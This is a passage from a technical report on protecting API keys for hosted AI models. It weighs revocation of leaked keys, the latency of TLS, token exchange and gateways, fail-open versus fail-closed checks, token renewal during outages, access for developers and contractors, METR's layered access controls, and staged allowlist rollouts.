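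The quarantine policy that Amazon applied to Permiso's exposed key is a similar compromise. It forbids some actions but leaves the key working, and Amazon told reporters that this reduces the risk without disrupting customers. Amazon has reason to be cautious because it can't know which of the customer's programs depend on the key. But the compromise leaves many keys usable. Truffle's researchers had the complete credentials for 10,616 leaked keys, and 88 percent of them still worked on 10 August 2026. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 768 gave full control of an account.

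How quickly an owner should act also depends on who pays for the theft when an alert is missed. Railway estimates that thieves used $740,000 worth of AI services with its customers' keys. AWS and Google have begun to refund the charges, OpenAI is reviewing claims individually, and OpenRouter is holding to its no-refund policy. Railway has promised to cover what the providers don't. A company can't count on being reimbursed, so it should set *L* near the full price of the theft.

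For a restricted model, *L* also includes harm to people outside the company, and *C* may be small. If five evaluators at a vendor have access, suspending one for an hour only delays some tests. The developer should therefore suspend access on much weaker evidence than the support company would need to stop its own product.

Revoking a key works only if it disables every copy of the key and every credential obtained with it. Infobae reports that after the October break-ins, the platform Fireworks AI warned customers that deleting a key from a platform's settings doesn't cancel it, and advised them to check their records for requests they hadn't made. In a case like CrowdStrike's, the owner also has to cancel the temporary credentials the attacker obtained with the key, since these may keep working after the key is revoked.

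## Costs in latency, availability and developer access

Revoking a key by mistake interrupts legitimate work. Origin checks can also slow requests, block them when part of the check breaks, and keep out developers who need the model. The delay is usually the least serious of these problems.

### Costs per connection, per token and per request

Suppose a message takes 50 ms to travel from the support company's cluster to the model provider and back. Setting up a new TCP and TLS 1.3 connection then takes two of these round trips:

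| Time | What happens at the client |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | It sends the opening TCP packet |
| 50 ms | It receives the reply and sends its first TLS message |
| 100 ms | It receives the server's certificate, finishes the handshake and sends the prompt |
| 150 ms, plus the provider's processing time | It receives the start of the answer |

The product would wait the same 100 ms with an ordinary API key, so checking origin doesn't cause the wait. A client certificate adds only some data and the computation for a signature. It doesn't add a round trip, because the client can send its certificate and signature together with the prompt.

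Later requests skip the handshake if the product keeps the connection open. A function that starts afresh for each customer message has to wait for the handshake every time.

A token exchange on a new connection takes about 150 ms (100 ms to connect and 50 ms for the exchange), plus processing time. If the product sends one request a second and each token lasts an hour, the delay averages about 0.04 ms per request over 3,600 requests. For a build job that sends only 20 prompts, it averages 7.5 ms per prompt, which is negligible in a job that lasts several minutes. In Anthropic's examples, the exchange and the prompt go to the same host, so a program can use one connection for both. The exchange then delays the first prompt by only 50 ms.

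The service also has to check the token on every request. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, measured how long this takes for a new protocol that lets AI agents prove who delegated a task to them. On an Apple M3 Max, verifying a signed token took an average of 0.049 ms in Rust and 0.189 ms in Python. Creating and checking a token raised the time for a simple tool call from 0.301 to 0.523 ms, a 74 percent increase that was so large only because the call itself did almost nothing. When one agent passed a task to another and both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 2.35 ms of the 2,749 ms total.

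Prakash repeated the Gemini test only ten times, and the verifier checked each token without contacting another server. A service that must query another server to check each token adds a round trip to every request, which would add far more delay than the cryptography.

### How long models take to start answering

A model's delay is usually measured by its time to first token, the time between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this with prompts of various lengths, over open connections and with the models' reasoning turned off. For prompts of about 50,000 tokens, it estimates 1.32 seconds for GPT-6 Sol and 2.34 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol.

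The range across models is much wider. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed waits from 0.43 seconds for a small model, North Mini Code, to 644 seconds for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, where it reasons for a long time before answering. These figures include network time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the tests run from a single Google data centre region, so a company elsewhere may see different waits.

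The 100 ms needed to open a new connection is therefore close to a quarter of the wait for the fastest model and too small to notice in the wait for the slowest. A company has good reason to keep connections open if it uses a small model to complete sentences as someone types, but it can ignore the handshake time when it gives an agent a ten-minute task.

### Mutual TLS and service meshes

The company may use a service mesh inside its cluster. This is a layer of software that encrypts traffic between programs and checks which ones may communicate. Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, tested mutual TLS with and without a mesh. They sent between 320 and 12,800 requests a second to a server that waited 200 ms before each reply to imitate real work.

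Without a mesh, mutual TLS raised the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99 percent of requests finish, by up to 3 percent, or about 7 ms on a baseline of 0.22 seconds. The comparison was with no encryption at all, so the increase should be smaller for a company that already uses ordinary TLS. Processor and memory use rose far more, by up to 100 percent.

Adding a service mesh raised latency by 8 to 166 percent, with Istio Ambient adding the least and standard Istio the most. Standard Istio puts a proxy beside every program, and by default each proxy reads the whole HTTP request. Bremler Barr and colleagues found that this reading accounts for much of the delay.

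*Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) found the same cause of the delay in another mesh, Cilium. Checking each HTTP request took about three times as long as checking only addresses and ports, and reading the requests accounted for 62 to 77 percent of the increase. The slower check can restrict a program to particular paths on a server. But its rules don't cover the request body, so it can't restrict which models the program uses at a service that reads the model's name from the body.

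Published figures for Istio's standard proxies vary enormously:

| Source | Load | Added latency at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| *TraDE* | 1,000 requests a second over 2 to 64 connections | 0.248 ms |
| Linkerd | 200 requests a second | 19.9 ms |
| Bremler Barr and colleagues | 3,200 requests a second over 1,600 connections | 380 ms |

*TraDE* (2024) cites its figure from a test of Istio 1.21.2, while Linkerd (2025), a competing mesh, published its own comparison. The largest figure is about 1,500 times the smallest. The number of connections probably explains some of the difference, but the hardware and settings differed too. A company would need to test at its own load to know whether any of these figures applies to it.

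### Gateways and private endpoints

A gateway between the caller and the model adds latency, and most published measurements of this latency come from companies that sell gateways. Edgee's *I benchmarked six AI Gateways, including ours* is among the more informative, because Edgee published its test code and also called the model providers directly for comparison. It ran the test with short prompts from 43 Google Cloud regions on 5 and 6 August 2026. For GPT-5.4, the median time to first token was 774 ms without a gateway. The six gateways added between 24 ms (Edgee) and 944 ms (Kong).

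In Edgee's test, the ranking of gateways also depended on how Edgee compared the measurements. In Asia, Cloudflare's gateway was 41 ms faster than Edgee's when Edgee pooled all the measurements, but 6 ms slower when Edgee compared requests made seconds apart from the same region. A difference of a few dozen milliseconds is therefore little evidence that one gateway is faster than another.

The largest delay came from a gateway that held back the answer until the model had finished writing it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kong's gateway took 5,101 ms to deliver the first token and 5,102 ms to deliver the whole answer. Edgee looked for a setting to fix this and couldn't find one. VMware (2026) calls this kind of delay a "streaming tax".

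Gateways that a company runs itself can be much faster, since the request doesn't have to travel to another firm. Tetrate's *Envoy AI Gateway Latency* reports that VMware measured an added delay of about 2 ms, or 0.01 percent, in a test of the open-source Envoy AI Gateway. Tetrate sells a product built on that gateway. If 2 ms is 0.01 percent of the total, the requests took around 20 seconds, so the percentage is tiny largely because the answers were long.

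Two figures for Bifrost, another open-source gateway, show why readers should be careful with vendors' numbers. *Best Open Source AI Gateway in 2026*, by Batta, who helps maintain Bifrost, puts its overhead at 11 microseconds at 5,000 requests a second. LiteLLM, a competitor, reports 4.5 ms for Bifrost, about 400 times as much, and 0.7 ms for its own new gateway. The two Bifrost figures could both be accurate, because LiteLLM's is a 99th percentile and Batta doesn't say whether the 11 microseconds is an average, a median or something else. LiteLLM's older Python gateway added 257.7 ms in the same test, so a company that already uses it may gain more from upgrading than from changing vendor.

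Set against GPT-6 Sol's wait of 1.32 seconds, the main costs look like this:

| Cost | Time | Compared with the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, spread over 3,600 requests | 0.04 ms | 0.003 percent |
| Verifying a signed token in Python | 0.189 ms | 0.01 percent |
| Hosted gateway in Edgee's GPT-5.4 test | 24 to 944 ms | 2 to 72 percent |
| New connection | 100 ms | 8 percent |
| Token exchange for a single request | 150 ms | 11 percent |

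The delay from a private endpoint depends mostly on the route. Software on Amazon's cloud that uses OpenAI's Private Link has to go through Azure first, which may lengthen every round trip. A company can measure the difference by sending the same short request over the private and public routes at the same time of day.

### Failing open and failing closed

A service that can't complete a check must either accept the request, which is called failing open, or refuse it, which is called failing closed. If an address check fails open, anyone with a valid key can use the account from anywhere. If the key check fails open too, people can use it without a valid key. Failing closed keeps thieves out, but it also stops the support product, even though the model is working and the product's requests are legitimate.

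For the support company's own account, the choice between failing open and failing closed depends on why the check broke. As before, suppose that an hour without the product costs $5,000 and that a theft costs $50,000. If the check breaks by accident, there may be a 1 percent chance that a thief with the key tries to use it during that hour. Failing open then costs $500 on average, a tenth of the cost of failing closed. But if a thief broke the check on purpose, for example by flooding the server that runs it, the theft is almost certain and failing open costs about $50,000. If thieves know that a service fails open, they also have a reason to attack the check.

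A developer that restricts a dangerous model should fail closed, meaning it blocks requests when it can't verify their origin, because the people misuse would harm never agreed to the risk. With a hosted allowlist, the provider decides for its customers whether to block or allow these requests.

When its usual check is unavailable, a service can sometimes fall back on a slower one. Mostafaei and Van Liempd made the checking of HTTP requests faster by moving it from Cilium's proxy into the application. If the application loses its connection to the software that distributes the rules, Cilium goes on checking requests through the proxy. But their design refuses a request if it can't match the source address to a known program. This can happen briefly after a new container starts, so the calling program should retry before reporting an error.

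### Renewing a token during an outage

A federated program depends on the token exchange as well as the model endpoint. If each were down for 43 minutes a month, at different times, a program that needed both for every request would be down for 86 minutes. Reusing a token avoids most of the extra downtime.

Anthropic's client libraries start to renew a token before it expires. For a token that expires at 13:00:00, the schedule is:

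1. At 12:58:00, the library tries to get a new token. If it can't reach the exchange, it continues to use the old one.
2. At 12:59:30, it tries again. If this attempt fails, it reports an error instead of using a token so close to expiry.

An outage that begins just before 12:58:00 and lasts less than 90 seconds does no harm. One that begins just after a successful renewal can last almost an hour without stopping the program. For an outage of *d* seconds that begins at a random moment, and a token that lasts *L* seconds, the chance of an interruption is

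*P* = (*d* − 90) / (*L* − 120),

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. The divisor is the time between renewals, since the library normally replaces each token 120 seconds early. The formula assumes that the program sends requests constantly.

| Length of the outage | One-hour token | Ten-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 5 minutes | 6 percent | 44 percent |
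| 10 minutes | 15 percent | 100 percent |
| 30 minutes | 49 percent | 100 percent |

A shorter-lived token gives a thief less time to use it, but it also makes the program more dependent on the exchange. If the support product used SPIRE's five-minute tokens, it would be in the right-hand column, because its Claude tokens could last at most ten minutes.

If the product runs as 100 containers that renew their tokens at different times, a ten-minute outage with one-hour tokens would stop about 15 of them. The company could probably carry on with the other 85. But a container that starts during the outage has no old token to use, so automatic restarts could increase the number that stop. A build job has the same problem because it usually starts without a token.

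Longer token lifetimes are usually a safer way to get through an outage than keeping an API key as a backup.

### Access for the laptop, the build system and the contractor

A strict rule is easy to apply to the production cluster, which has one address, but the developer's laptop changes address as it moves between networks. The company could ask the developer to connect through a VPN with a fixed exit address and add that address to the allowlist. If the VPN adds 80 ms to each round trip, a prompt on a new connection takes 240 ms longer, because the two handshakes and the prompt each take one round trip. The developer would also lose access whenever the VPN failed.

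An interactive login would let the developer work from anywhere without a VPN. The developer would sign in with a hardware security key each morning and receive a token for the day. Unlike an IP address, this login identifies a person, but it doesn't suit a program that has to run overnight.

It may be simplest to run experiments in a separate project with no address allowlist, a low spending limit and no access to customers' data. Anyone who stole its key could spend perhaps $100. At OpenAI, the allowlist would be switched on only for the production project, not for the whole organisation.

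The build system can already prove its identity with a signed token, so it doesn't need a fixed IP address. If the company wants one anyway, it can run the jobs on its own machines and route their traffic through a gateway with a fixed IP address. It then has to maintain those machines, and every job stops if the gateway fails.

Giving VPN accounts to the two or three people doing the contractor's work would be more precise than allowing the firm's whole office IP range. The accounts should expire on the day the contract ends. If the company also requires approved machines, it may have to lend the contractor laptops, since the contractor's firm may not let a client manage its computers.

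Someone will eventually need access that the normal rules don't allow. Suppose the production cluster's exit fails at two in the morning and the engineer on duty is at home. The company could prepare emergency access that works like this:

1. The engineer asks for access, and a second person approves it.
2. The engineer receives a credential that can call only the product's usual model and expires after an hour.
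3. Every use of the credential sends an alert to several people.
4. Someone reviews the records the next day.

Emergency access should expire automatically because people forget to remove exceptions once the crisis is over. It also has to work without the systems it is meant to replace. If it requires a login through the VPN that has just failed, it is useless, so the company should practise using it to find such dependencies.

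An owner at an OpenAI customer can also get access by signing in to OpenAI's website from home and adding an address to the allowlist, but has to remember to remove the address afterwards.

### Do strict rules push people towards personal keys?

Developers who object to strict rules say that people work around them. Someone with a deadline whose request fails can borrow a colleague's key or open a personal account. The personal account has no allowlist, and the company can't see its records or spending alerts. The work, and perhaps customers' data, then moves from the protected official account to an unprotected one.

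Whether this makes a strict rule counterproductive depends on how much work moves. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a theft under a loose rule, *b* the chance under a strict one, and *c* the chance for work done with personal keys. If a share *s* of the work moves to personal keys, the strict rule still reduces the overall risk when

*s* < (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*).

With invented values of 4, 1 and 10 percent, a rule does more good than harm only if it pushes less than a third of the work onto personal keys.

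Supporters of strict rules reply that exceptions tend to become permanent, and that even a brief one carries some risk, since thieves tried Permiso's exposed key within minutes. An alert about a new address is also much less informative if developers may use a key from anywhere.

The evidence doesn't settle whether strict rules push developers into unsafe shortcuts. 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared keys, which shows that sharing is common but not that strict rules cause it. The coding tool Cursor is a clearer example for the developers' side, because a team that wanted to use it with Azure had to open a public endpoint. Keeper describes teams that expose an internal endpoint to speed up testing, but they may have done so because security got in the way or because nothing stopped them from cutting corners.

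Both sides have reason to want the approved route to be the quickest. If a developer can get a low-limit key in two minutes, a personal account offers little advantage. The company can also block personal Claude accounts on its own network with the proxy header described earlier, but this doesn't affect a laptop at home.

### METR's access to confidential models

METR sometimes receives access to models that their developers haven't released, and has published an outline of how it protected that access as of 17 February 2026. A researcher who wants to send a prompt to such a model has to get through several layers:

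1. The researcher signs in with FIDO2, a login standard based on cryptographic keys instead of passwords. Most services also require a device that METR has approved.
2. The researcher connects to a VPN, which requires the same central login.
3. The request goes to an endpoint inside a private cloud network.
4. An internal proxy checks a token on every request before allowing it through.

Each layer blocks a different kind of unauthorized access. There is no password to steal, and a copied token doesn't work from outside the VPN. Only the researchers evaluating a model can send it prompts and read its answers, so other employees can't use it even with a valid login and an approved laptop. The gateway that let the contractor use a restricted model lacked this last condition.

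METR also limits what people know. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and don't name the developer even when everyone in the conversation knows it. Someone who broke into METR's chat system would therefore have trouble working out which models METR had.

METR gives no figures for the delay these layers add or the staff time they take. The layers are probably reasonable for a few researchers working with confidential models, but they would be a burden for a developer testing a chatbot. They also did not cover every key METR's staff used. The theft in March shows that a key can end up outside a carefully protected system, but it does not show that the system's rules were the reason.

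### Switching on a rule in stages

OpenAI advises customers to try an allowlist on one non-critical project first, while keeping a tested route from an allowed address. Before enabling it for the whole organisation, they should check the exit addresses of production, staging, build and disaster-recovery systems in every affected project.

Disaster recovery is the easiest of these to forget. Suppose the support company keeps a backup cluster at 198.51.100.7 and uses it only when the main one fails. If the allowlist contains only 203.0.113.10, the backup will start, but OpenAI will refuse all its requests. Someone then has to find the cause, add the address and wait up to 15 minutes during the outage. A test request from the backup cluster would reveal the problem before an outage.

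The company could introduce its rule in this order:

1. It collects the source addresses of all its requests for at least a month, so that it also finds jobs that run only at the end of the month.
2. It switches the rule on for a test project, waits 15 minutes, and sends requests from an allowed address and a forbidden one.
3. It sets up the VPN, the low-limit project and emergency access, and asks the developer and contractor to try them.
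4. It switches the rule on for production at a quiet time, with someone ready to reverse it.
5. It sends a request from every system that should have access, including the backup cluster.

Reversing the rule can also take up to 15 minutes, so a mistake at a busy time could interrupt the company's service for that long even if someone notices it at once.

A staged rollout can also provide some of the missing evidence about personal keys. If the company applies the rule to half its development teams first, it can compare how much each half uses the official keys over the next month. If official use fell sharply among the restricted teams but they still produced as much software, that would suggest they had found another way to reach a model.
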